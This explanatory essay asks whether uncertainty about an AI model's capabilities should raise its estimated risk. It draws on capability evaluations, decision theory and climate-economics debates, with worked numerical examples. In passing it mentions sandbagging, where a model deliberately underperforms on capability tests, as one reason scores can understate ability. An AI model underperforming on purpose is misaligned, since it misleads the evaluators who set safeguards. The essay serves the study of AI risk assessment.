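# Should greater uncertainty about an AI system's capabilities raise its estimated risk?

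## What the question asks

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, raised its published rating of one catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" and gave increased uncertainty as the reason. The uncertainty was about how models behave, and Anthropic attributed it to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests in its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released a few weeks later. A developer can also face the decision of whether to raise a risk estimate when it does not know what its model can do. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether an AI system could break into a company's network. Some people think the system's estimated risk should then go up. Others think uncertainty alone is no reason to change the estimate, or that the estimate should sometimes fall.

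Part of this dispute is about what words mean. "Risk" can refer to a belief, a label or a precaution, and "more uncertain" means little without a stated comparison.

### Capability, tests and expected harm

A system's capability is what it can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it. This differs from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code but refuse nearly every request for it. A capability evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, meant to measure a capability, often one that people could use for serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without human help.

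In a hypothetical cyber test, a developer builds a practice network that resembles a mid-sized firm's computer system. The AI model has to find an exposed web server, break into it, find a stored password, use it to enter a second machine, and copy a file from the firm's database. An attempt succeeds only if the model copies the file. The model succeeds in two of ten attempts.

Whether two in ten is alarming depends on the developer's capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which it must add safeguards or stop. For the cyber test, the threshold might be the ability to guide an unskilled person through a complete break-in at a defended company. Anthropic defines its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in a similar way. The lower one, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers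 a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies list in advance the safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold, while others carry out a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Under either approach, someone has to judge which score on the practice network meets the threshold.

The score also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. In the cyber test, the developer might give the model a network scanner and a file for notes, and let it work for eight hours instead of one.

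The reason for all this testing is the harm that might follow. Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Say the developer thinks it 90 percent likely that its model adds little to the tools criminals already have, and would cause $1 million of extra damage a year. It gives the other 10 percent to the possibility that the model really can carry amateurs through break-ins, at $100 million a year. Expected harm is then

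0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $10.9 million.

More than nine tenths of that figure comes from the case the developer thinks unlikely. Small changes in the probability of the bad case therefore change the figure a great deal, and a best guess about the model ("it probably adds little") can be correct and still be a poor guide to expected harm.

Companies reason this way, at least on paper. In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic treats risk as the total expected harm that precautions fail to stop, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It splits each part of that total into the probability of the problem, the expected harm if the problem occurs, and the share of that harm that goes unmitigated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, accepts the split as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since he does not know how anyone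 would add up the terms. The same doubt applies to the $10.9 million, because the inputs are somebody's opinion, even though the arithmetic is trivial.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The simplest source of uncertainty is sampling. A model's behavior varies between attempts, so ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed over thousands. With two successes in ten, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Twenty successes in a hundred give the same score but a narrower interval, roughly 13 to 29 percent. Ten failures in a row don't rule out a substantial success rate either, since a model with a true success rate of 26 percent will still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty.

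A developer can calculate the size of sampling error and reduce it by running more attempts, but can do neither for the uncertainty that comes from elicitation. If the model did badly because its tools were clumsy, a thousand more attempts with the same tools will only measure more precisely how well it does with those tools. The error can be large in a task with several steps. Suppose that each of the five steps in the cyber test succeeds 72 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds in 0.72⁵, or 19 percent, of attempts, which fits the observed two in ten. If better tools raise each step to 90 percent, the chain succeeds in 59 percent of attempts, about three times as often.

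A model can also score low because it refused to engage with the task or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both. One remedy is upper-bound elicitation, which aims to draw out enough of the model's ability that the result can serve as a ceiling on what realistic users could get from it. A test can also hide ability when it is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly every task in it and a stronger model gets the same score as a weaker one.

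Even if a developer knew the model's true success rate exactly and had elicited its full capabilities, the developer would still not know how much harm to expect, because the practice network differs from real ones. No security staff watch it, its weaknesses are ones the test's designers thought of, and nobody who attacks it risks prison. The score also doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack with the model's help, or what they would do once inside a network. Developers try to estimate harm from test results through threat modelling, in which they and outside experts work out how an attack would unfold and which steps hold attackers back.

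The Frontier Model Forum described three kinds of assessment, and they leave gaps of different sizes:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on tests of programming and security knowledge, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. Nobody measures an attack at all.
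- A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as moving from the first machine to the second. The result is only as good as the experts' opinion about the bottleneck.
- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often the first group succeeds. It needs no assumption about bottlenecks, but it costs much more, and it remains a simulation.

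Real results often have several of these problems at once. When Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run online influence campaigns, the model scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people, and more attempts would not have fixed either problem.

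### Estimate, rating and decision

A developer that becomes less sure of an AI system's capabilities can raise its risk estimate, raise its risk rating, or tighten its safeguards. The risk estimate is a belief about expected harm or about the probability of a named harm. The risk rating is a published label, such as "very low" or "low", which may mix belief with caution. Decisions about safeguards cover what the model will refuse, who may use it, and whether the company releases it.

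In the cyber test, the developer estimates a 5 percent chance that its model will lead to a major break-in within a year. It publishes any estimate under 10 percent as "low". Then an engineer discovers that the network scanner crashed in some of the test runs, and no one can tell how many. The developer might conclude that the crashes hid some successes and raise its estimate to 8 percent, leaving the label and the safeguards unchanged. Or it might have reason to think that the crashes made little difference and keep its estimate at 5 percent, but publish "moderate" because it no longer wants to sound sure. Or it might leave both the estimate and the label alone and block requests for attack code until it has repeated the test, since two weeks of blocking would cause little disruption.

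Each of these has a counterpart in practice, or something near one. In the August 2026 case, the label changed more than the argument behind it. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), quoted Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", which a reader could not have known from the new label alone. In the same month, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI could have made that decision while thinking that Astra probably lacked those capabilities. Uncertainty can also leave a decision unchanged. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its CB-2 threshold, and released the general-access version,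 Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the model before it.

Developers can build in caution in advance with a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level they believe is dangerous. A developer that thinks danger begins when its model completes half of the practice attacks might act when it completes one in five. If its measurements become less reliable, the developer can lower the trigger to one in ten without changing what it believes about the model.

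The separation matters because a good argument about one of these can be a bad argument about another. For example, if a safeguard is cheap, that is a strong reason to apply it, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. Two people may seem to disagree about whether uncertainty "should raise the risk" when one only wants the safeguard and the other only objects to raising the estimate.

### More uncertain than what?

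Two analysts look at the cyber test. One thinks the model's true success rate is equally likely to be 15 or 25 percent. The other thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 40 percent. Both expect 20 percent on average, but the second is less certain. Economists call the change from the first belief to the second a mean-preserving spread, because the distribution gets wider while its average stays the same. The effect of this change on expected harm depends on the harm curve, which gives the expected harm at each level of capability.

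"More uncertain" can also mean that the score is the same but the measurement is noisier, as when a model succeeds in two of ten attempts rather than twenty of a hundred. Unlike in the case of the two analysts, the average can differ here. An analyst who has seen earlier models of this size succeed about once in twenty attempts will move her estimate much further from that figure after a hundred new attempts than after ten. The same 20 percent score therefore gives her a different best guess after each test, and which guess is higher depends on what she believed beforehand.

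There may also be no test at all. The estimate then rests on whatever else the developer knows, such as the model's size, its scores on general benchmarks and the record of its predecessors. The reason the test is missing is also evidence of what it would have found, and that evidence differs between a company that ran out of time and one that preferred not to look. A saturated test falls between a noisy test and no test, because its score gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. Anthropic was in roughly this position in August 2026 with an unreleased model that it called Model 2. In a passage that Axios quoted, the company wrote that it was "less confident" than before in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability.

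Whether greater uncertainty should raise the estimated risk depends on which of these comparisons we make. People who claim that uncertainty raises risk seldom say which one they mean.

### Four views

The first view is that harm rises faster and faster as capability grows, which makes the harm curve convex. A wider spread of possible capabilities around the same average therefore raises expected harm.

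The opposing view is that greater uncertainty can raise, lower or leave unchanged the estimated risk, depending on how harm varies with capability, what evaluators knew before the test and how the test tends to err.

Others hold that ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, deserves extra weight of its own. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), defends a strong form of this view for AI policy in general. Under his approach, regulators facing a possible catastrophe choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

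The last view puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show by a rule-out that a dangerous capability is absent. A rule-out is a finding, with stated confidence, that the model is below a capability threshold. If developers cannot show this, they must treat the model as though it had the capability.

The four do not all address the same question. The dispute over the harm curve is about the estimate, whereas a burden of proof governs the decision, so a developer could consistently accept that burden and still hold that its estimate should not change. Extra weight for ambiguity is harder to classify. Some of its defenders treat it as a rule for choosing under ignorance, which does not change beliefs about the risk, but when a company includes the extra weight in a published rating, it looks like a belief about the model.

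## The view that wider uncertainty means more expected harm

If the harm curve is convex, widening the range of possible capabilities around the same average raises expected harm, because the worse possibilities add more harm than the milder ones remove. This conclusion doesn't depend on pessimism about AI or a special dislike of uncertainty. Whether real harm curves are convex is a separate and harder question.

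### Jensen's inequality

Suppose harm equals the square of a model's capability. A model with a capability of exactly 4 then causes 16 units of harm. If the developer instead thinks that capabilities of 2 and 6 are equally likely, the average capability is still 4, but expected harm rises to 20, the average of 4 and 36. It rises because going from 4 to 6 adds 20 units of harm, while going from 4 to 2 removes only 12.

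The same happens with any two equally likely values. Call their average m and the distance of each from the average d. Expected harm is then

½(m − d)² + ½(m + d)² = m² + d².

The cross terms cancel and d² is left over. With an average of 4 and a distance of 2, that gives 16 + 4.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen published in 1906. For any convex curve, the average height is at least the height at the average input. This is because a convex curve never falls below the straight line that just touches it at the average input. Rises and falls along a straight line cancel, so the line's average height equals its height where it touches the curve, and the curve's average height can't be lower. For c², the line that touches the curve at c = 4 is 8c − 16. Its height is 0 at c = 2 and 32 at c = 6, an average of 16. The curve is 4 higher at both points, so its average is 20.

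The proof works for any number of possible values and any probabilities. If the harm curve is straight, spread doesn't change expected harm, and if it is concave, the inequality reverses.

### What counts as a wider spread

The two analysts from earlier both expected a success rate of 20 percent, but one thought the true rate was either 15 or 25 percent and the other thought it was either 0 or 40. If harm grows with the square of the success rate, in percentage points, an analyst certain of 20 percent would expect 400 units of harm, while the first analyst expects 425 and the second 800.

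The second belief is clearly wider than the first, but most pairs of beliefs are harder to compare. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) considered four plausible definitions of what makes one uncertain quantity, X, "more variable" than another, Y: X equals Y plus noise, X has more probability in its tails, every risk-averse person prefers Y to X, or X has the larger variance. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent to each other but not to the fourth.

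The two analysts' beliefs illustrate the equivalence. Adding noise turns the first belief into the second. It replaces a rate of 15 percent with a 5 in 8 chance of 0 and a 3 in 8 chance of 40, which still averages 15, and it reverses those odds for a rate of 25 percent. Together, the two gambles give an even chance of 0 or 40. By Jensen's inequality, neither gamble can lower expected harm on a convex curve, so the added noise can't either. Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote about people with concave utility functions, but their proof carries over because a convex harm curve is a concave utility function turned upside down.

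Their description of the tails takes the form of an integral condition. Let F(x) be the probability, under the narrower belief, that capability is at most x, and let G(x) be the same for the wider belief. On a scale from 0 to 1, the condition is

∫₀ʸ [G(x) − F(x)] dx ≥ 0 for every y, with equality at y = 1.

The equality at the top means the two averages match. The inequality below it means the wider belief can be formed from the narrower one through a series of mean-preserving spreads, each of which moves probability outward from the middle. For the two analysts, in percentage points, the integral rises to 7.5 at y = 15, stays there until y = 25, and falls back to zero at y = 40. An analyst can check this condition without trying every possible harm curve.

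It also fails for many pairs of beliefs, which is why the ordering is only partial. Suppose one team thinks the success rate is either 10 or 30 percent, with equal probability. Another gives 97.5 percent probability to a rate of 18 percent and 2.5 percent probability to a rate of 98 percent. Both average 20 percent. If harm begins only above a rate of 50 percent and then rises linearly, the second team expects more harm, because the first rules out such rates. If harm instead begins above 20 percent, the first team expects more than twice as much harm as the second. Both harm curves are convex. The second team's variance is about 50 percent larger than the first's, so ranking the teams by variance gives the wrong answer for one of the two curves. Even someone who is sure that harm is convex therefore learns little about expected harm from hearing that the error bars got wider, unless they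 also know where the extra probability went.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that convexity is both necessary and sufficient. If a curve steepens in one region and flattens in another, some mean-preserving spreads raise its average and others lower it. The claim that more uncertainty always means more expected harm therefore requires a harm curve that is convex over the whole range of capabilities being considered.

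### When each step multiplies harm

How much difference the spread makes depends on how sharply the curve bends. On the c² curve the effect was modest. Suppose instead that each unit of capability multiplies harm by e, about 2.72, so that harm is eˣ at capability x. Suppose also that the developer's belief about x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average m and standard deviation σ. Expected harm is the integral of eˣ times the bell curve, and completing the square in the exponent turns that product into

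e^(m + σ²/2) × (a bell curve with the same σ, centered on m + σ²).

A bell curve integrates to 1, so expected harm is e^(m + σ²/2). Uncertainty therefore multiplies the harm at the best guess, eᵐ, by e^(σ²/2).

| σ | Expected harm, relative to harm at the best guess | 95 percent range of harm, as a factor either way | Probability of the capabilities that supply the top half of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
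| 0.5 | 1.13 | 2.7 | 31 percent |
| 1 | 1.65 | 7.1 | 16 percent |
| 2 | 7.39 | 50 | 2.3 percent |

Because σ is squared, the correction is small when uncertainty is low but grows rapidly as uncertainty widens. A developer that knows the harm to within a factor of about three can nearly ignore the correction, but one that knows it only to within a factor of 50 should expect more than seven times the harm in its best guess.

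The last column follows from the shifted bell curve. At σ = 2, half of the expected harm comes from capabilities more than two standard deviations above the best guess. The developer gives capabilities that high a probability of about one in forty. The harm will turn out lower than the expected figure about 84 percent of the time, so a forecaster who gets the expected value right will usually look alarmist. A developer that reports only the most likely outcome won't see any effect of uncertainty.

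### The argument in climate science

Climate researchers made this argument publicly before anyone made it about AI. They applied it to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues wrote *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) in response to politicians and commentators who used uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions. They simulated beliefs with the same mean, a best estimate of 3°C, and standard deviations from 0.5 to 2.5°C. Each belief followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and no values below zero.

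As the spread grew from the smallest to the largest of these, the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06 percent to 14.5 percent. The chance of less than 2°C, which many regard as the safe limit, also rose, from about 1 percent to 42.5 percent. Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that economists broadly agree that damage accelerates with warming, so the extra hot outcomes add more expected damage than the extra mild ones remove.

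One damage curve, from the economist William Nordhaus, gives the loss as a share of world output as −0.0045T + 0.0035T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius. A certain 3°C of warming costs 1.8 percent of output. If warming is uncertain but still averages 3°C, the expected loss is 1.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5°C and 4.0 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5°C. Uncertainty alone can therefore roughly double the expected loss, even though the curve bends fairly gently.

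They held the average fixed as the upper tail grew. This pushes the most likely value and the median down, which makes the comparison less favorable to their conclusion. If the *most likely* value had stayed at 3°C instead, the average would have risen too, and expected damage would have increased because of both the higher average and the wider spread. The distinction also applies to AI, because a developer who says "our best guess hasn't changed, but we're less sure" usually means the most likely value. If the added uncertainty is mostly on the high side, as it is when a test is saturated, the developer's average has gone up even though the developer reports no change in its best guess.

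The second part of *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* uses simulations to show that greater uncertainty also makes emission cuts more likely to miss a temperature target. The UN's climate panel calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is at most 5 percent. The economist John Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that people insure themselves against car crashes that are extremely unlikely by that definition. He attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to extremely unlikely outcomes, much as in the bottom row of the table above.

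### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All of this concerns a wider spread around a fixed average. Another argument for raising the estimate needs no harm curve, and it applies when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the condition that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

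P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its argument until the figure fell to one in a billion, the total would only drop from 11 in a million to 10.

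A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not high compared with error rates in other fields. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the leading journals get. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, and about 11 percent of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these figures come from risk assessments, though, and many of the statistical errors were rounding mistakes that wouldn't overturn a conclusion.

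Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into failures of theory, of the model built from the theory, and of calculation. The cyber test described earlier could fail in roughly the same three ways. The developer might misunderstand how attackers work, the practice network might differ from real ones in a way that matters, or the scanner might crash without anyone noticing.

The weak point in the formula is the last number, the risk if the argument fails. Nobody can measure it, and if the reviewer had put it at one in a million instead of 1 in 100, the total would not have moved at all. A reasonable stand-in is the risk the reviewer would have estimated if the developer had never made its argument. That estimate would be very small for a large asteroid strike. People's starting estimates vary widely for a new AI model that is stronger than any before it, so the correction will vary too.

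Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in a risk estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But they argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The effect reverses for estimates close to 1 and is negligible for moderate ones, as in their example of a correction that turns 10 percent into 10.001 percent. The argument therefore supports a floor under very small estimates but gives no reason to raise every estimate.

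*Probing the Improbable* used as its test case the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) returns to that case and cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Even if the chance of a flaw in the physics were one in a million, and the risk given a flaw were another one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², larger by a factor of 10²⁸. A court would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from the quoted number, and would do better to ask how likely the physicists are to be wrong.

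A developer can lower the floor by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But a test of attack skills and a test of biology knowledge are not independent if both rely on the model trying its best.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

In the exponential example, the developer knew σ. A developer that doesn't know σ has to average e^(σ²/2) over its possible values, and unlikely large values can dominate that average. If σ = 1 has a probability of 99 percent and σ = 4 has a probability of 1 percent, the multiplier is 0.99 × 1.65 + 0.01 × 2,981, or about 31, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Adding a one in 10,000 chance that σ = 6 raises the multiplier by more than 6,500. Unless the probabilities of large values shrink extremely fast, the average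 is infinite.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, built a theory of climate policy on this problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. It rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody knows the scale parameter, which plays the part of σ and sets how far outcomes can stray from the average. People have to learn it from a finite amount of evidence. Their starting belief gives large scales a probability that falls only as a power of the scale. The resulting belief about the future then has a fat upper tail, in which extreme outcomes lose probability more slowly than exponentially.
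- People are averse to risk at every level of wealth. In the usual version, an extra dollar becomes worth more and more, without limit, as consumption falls toward zero.
- No prior knowledge puts a cap on the losses.

The value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is then infinite. Weitzman did not take this literally. He set a floor under consumption, tied to how much people value the survival of civilization, and showed that the value of the extra unit grows without limit as people value survival more. In one of his numerical cases, the floor is about a thousandth of today's consumption and the chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe is half of one percent. In that case, society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove the danger.

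His explanation is that people learn about ordinary outcomes from evidence but learn very little about extreme ones, which are rare by definition. He concluded that, other things equal, the more speculative the probabilities of extreme events are, "the less ignorable" those events become. He argued that the burden of proof falls on analysts who leave out the tail. He also thought that a separate principle of ambiguity aversion might be unnecessary, because uncertainty about the scale already has such a strong effect in ordinary expected-utility theory.

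Weitzman's critics objected to the infinite expected value. The economist Robert Pindyck compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed belief about warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.7 percent chance of more than 20°C, and the thin-tailed one less than 0.005 percent. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption, with today's value set at 1, is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. But Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that this value should have an upper limit, even if the limit is a large multiple of the value of a human life. If the value stops rising at 10°C of warming, by which point nine tenths of consumption is lost, his formulas give about 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one. With other limits and damage curves, the thin tail can even give the higher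 value. A cap flattens the top of the curve, so Jensen's inequality no longer applies there.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but that the theorem's conditions are too special to cover most uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gave more detailed objections. He noted that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the millionth power, a conclusion nobody accepts.

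A fat tail isn't enough either, unless it is very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that their tail was too thin, unless people are about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. He also used ancient ice to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C on climate sensitivity, which would by itself rule out infinite expected harm.

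His other objection is that the theorem, as Weitzman stated it, does not include policy choices. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would make the future look terrible without making any policy look better than another.

Nordhaus distinguished two ways in which a tail can matter, which he called weak and strong tail dominance. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings, and they consider the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. Under weak tail dominance the right distance grows for a while and then settles, while under strong tail dominance it never settles and there is no best policy. He found no convincing case of the strong kind. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he still held that tail events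 need careful attention, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should be set aside.

Weitzman (2009) had already answered the first round of objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He wrote that he was less attached to the particular mathematics than to the ideas behind it. Any cap will remove the infinity, but the finite number that remains depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. Economists had chosen their damage curves to fit small amounts of warming and then extended them to extreme warming largely out of habit.

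Nordhaus and Pindyck have the stronger argument about infinity. But their criticism does not refute Weitzman's fallback position, which is enough to support the weaker claim that in some problems the expected harm depends mostly on outcomes for which there is almost no evidence. The earlier estimate of $10.9 million, most of which came from an unlikely case, is a small example.

### What carries over to AI

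Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI but didn't analyze it. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, and Nordhaus cited "robotic enslavement" as an exotic tail event. Weitzman guessed that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change, though he said this was based on little more than raw intuition.

Weitzman suggested comparing catastrophic risks by how far evidence and prior knowledge narrow the tail. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids because they can track orbits and count past collisions. By this standard, uncertainty about a new AI model's capabilities is at least as bad as uncertainty about the climate. Climate researchers have ice cores that go back 800,000 years and, when Weitzman wrote, had 22 published studies of a single well-defined quantity. A developer whose model has saturated a test has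 a lower bound on what the model can do, a few predecessors to compare it with, and no agreed unit for capability.

The lack of a unit for capability is a problem for the simplest version of the argument. A mean-preserving spread widens the uncertainty about capability while holding its average fixed, but both that average and the convexity of the harm curve depend on the scale used to measure capability. The same model's harm curve can steepen when the developer measures capability by success rate and flatten when it uses the length of the tasks the model can finish. The exponential example has this weakness too, because it defined one unit of capability as whatever increase multiplies harm by e. Converting the whole distribution from one scale to another leaves expected harm unchanged, but it changes which average the developer holds fixed when it says that only the uncertainty has grown.

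In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to apply catastrophe modeling to AI. They use a standard insurance model that calculates total loss from the number of harmful events and the size of each. They cite Weitzman's later work on climate as an example of a field that can quantify its tail risks. They argue that AI analysts can't do this yet because they can't even list the possible events. Some harms have already happened, some exist only in scenarios, and some nobody has thought of.

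An estimate based only on past events leaves out everything else, and since losses in the model are never negative, each omission makes the total too low. This favors the view that ignorance leads analysts to underestimate risk. Carpenter and colleagues propose having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, instead of simply adding a margin for what analysts can't imagine. They expect this to check exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a scenario can turn out to be less plausible than it sounded once it is described in detail.

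*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more directly that a large enough possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a danger that NASA dismissed. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely work with rough expert judgments. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

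If that is right, the argument from flawed reasoning applies only to tiny estimates. A possible mistake in the reasoning gives someone who already puts the risk from a model at 10 percent almost no reason to change that figure, but it should worry a developer much more if it rates the same risk "very low" based on a single chain of argument.

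## The view that uncertainty has no fixed direction

On this view, greater uncertainty about capabilities can raise or lower the estimated risk. The direction normally depends on the starting estimate, as it does when a safety argument may contain a flaw. It also depends on what the evaluators measured and how they combine their numbers. An expected value already averages over everything the developer is unsure about, so a developer that calculates one properly and then raises it "because we are uncertain" counts the same uncertainty twice.

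### Above and below a threshold

Product inspectors face a simple version of the problem. JCGM (2012), a measurement guide from an international metrology committee, gives the example of a rule that waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per liter. The inspector uses a range of plausible values for the true concentration to calculate the probability that it is within the limit.

A developer can do the same with a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 on some scale, and the developer's belief about its model follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model is above the threshold is

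P(above) = 1 − Φ((10 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes out lower than z standard deviations above its average. The fraction counts how many standard deviations lie between the developer's best guess and the threshold.

| Best guess | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (below the threshold) | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 12 (above the threshold) | 98% | 84% | 69% |

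Widening a bell curve moves the probability that a system exceeds the threshold toward 50 percent, but never past it. The probability rises if the best guess is below the threshold and falls if it is above. If the best guess is exactly at the threshold of 10, the probability stays at 50 percent. A developer that thinks its model is dangerous should therefore be less sure of that when its measurements become less precise.

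If all models above the threshold would do about the same harm, and models below it almost none, expected harm rises and falls with the probability that a model is above the threshold. The harm curve is then a step, convex at the bottom and concave at the top, so Jensen's inequality can't be used to show that greater uncertainty always raises or always lowers expected harm.

In practice the top row matters more, because developers mostly argue about models they believe are below a threshold. For those models, uncertainty should raise the estimate under the formula, sometimes by a lot. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 makes the probability about seven times as high. Someone who thinks uncertainty has no fixed direction can accept this, since the increase follows from the best guess being below the threshold.

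Even when the average estimate is below the threshold, the pattern depends on the bell curve. Of the two teams from earlier, one is split evenly between success rates of 10 and 30 percent, and the other is nearly sure of 18 percent, with a small chance of 98. If the threshold is 25 percent, the first team puts the chance that the model exceeds it at 50 percent. The second team puts it at only 2.5 percent, although its belief has the larger variance.

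### The same score from a worse test

The table holds the best guess fixed while the spread changes, but a developer with a new test result has to work out the best guess and the spread together. JCGM treats a measurement as an update to an existing belief, which often comes from earlier measurements of similar items. Evaluators use Bayes' theorem to combine that belief with the new reading.

For bell curves the rule is short. Let the starting belief, or prior, have average m and standard deviation τ. The test returns a score y with a random error whose standard deviation is s. The updated belief is again a bell curve, with

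average = w·y + (1 − w)·m

variance = (1 − w)·τ²

where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w is close to 1 for a very accurate test and close to 0 for a very poor one.

Suppose a developer expects, based on earlier models, that a new model will have a capability of 6, with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is again 10. Without any test, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is 2.3 percent. The next table shows how different test scores change that probability when the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 (accurate) or 4 (noisy).

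| Score | Accurate test: new best guess | Accurate test: P(above) | Noisy test: new best guess | Noisy test: P(above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | about 0 | 5.6 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 7.6 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 8.4 | 3.7% | 6.6 | 2.9% |
| 11 | 10.0 | 50% | 7.0 | 4.7% |

A score of 9 is alarming, but less so when it comes from the noisy test. The noisy test leaves the developer with a belief twice as wide as the accurate test would, but it moves the best guess only from 6 to 6.6, and the lower best guess reduces the estimated risk more than the extra width raises it. At a score of 11, the noisy test gives a far lower estimate of risk than the accurate one. At a reassuring score of 4, the noisy test gives the higher estimate. It leaves a 0.7 percent chance of a dangerous capability, which the accurate test practically rules out.

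A score of 8 on the accurate test means the model is probably better than the developer expected. But that score also lowers the probability that the model's capability is above 10, from 2.3 to 0.4 percent.

A developer that discovers its test was noisier than it had assumed should move its estimate back toward what it believed before the test. The estimate could rise or fall, depending on what the test had shown.

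The argument's main weakness is its dependence on the prior. A developer that expected a capability of 9 instead of 6 would start from a probability of 31 percent, and a noisy test would do little to change it. Earlier models are a poor guide to the first model of a new kind, and although developers can measure a test's noise by running it repeatedly, they have no similar way to check a prior. The formula also assumes that a test is as likely to overstate a model's capability as to understate it, which is doubtful when a model can fail for reasons other than inability.

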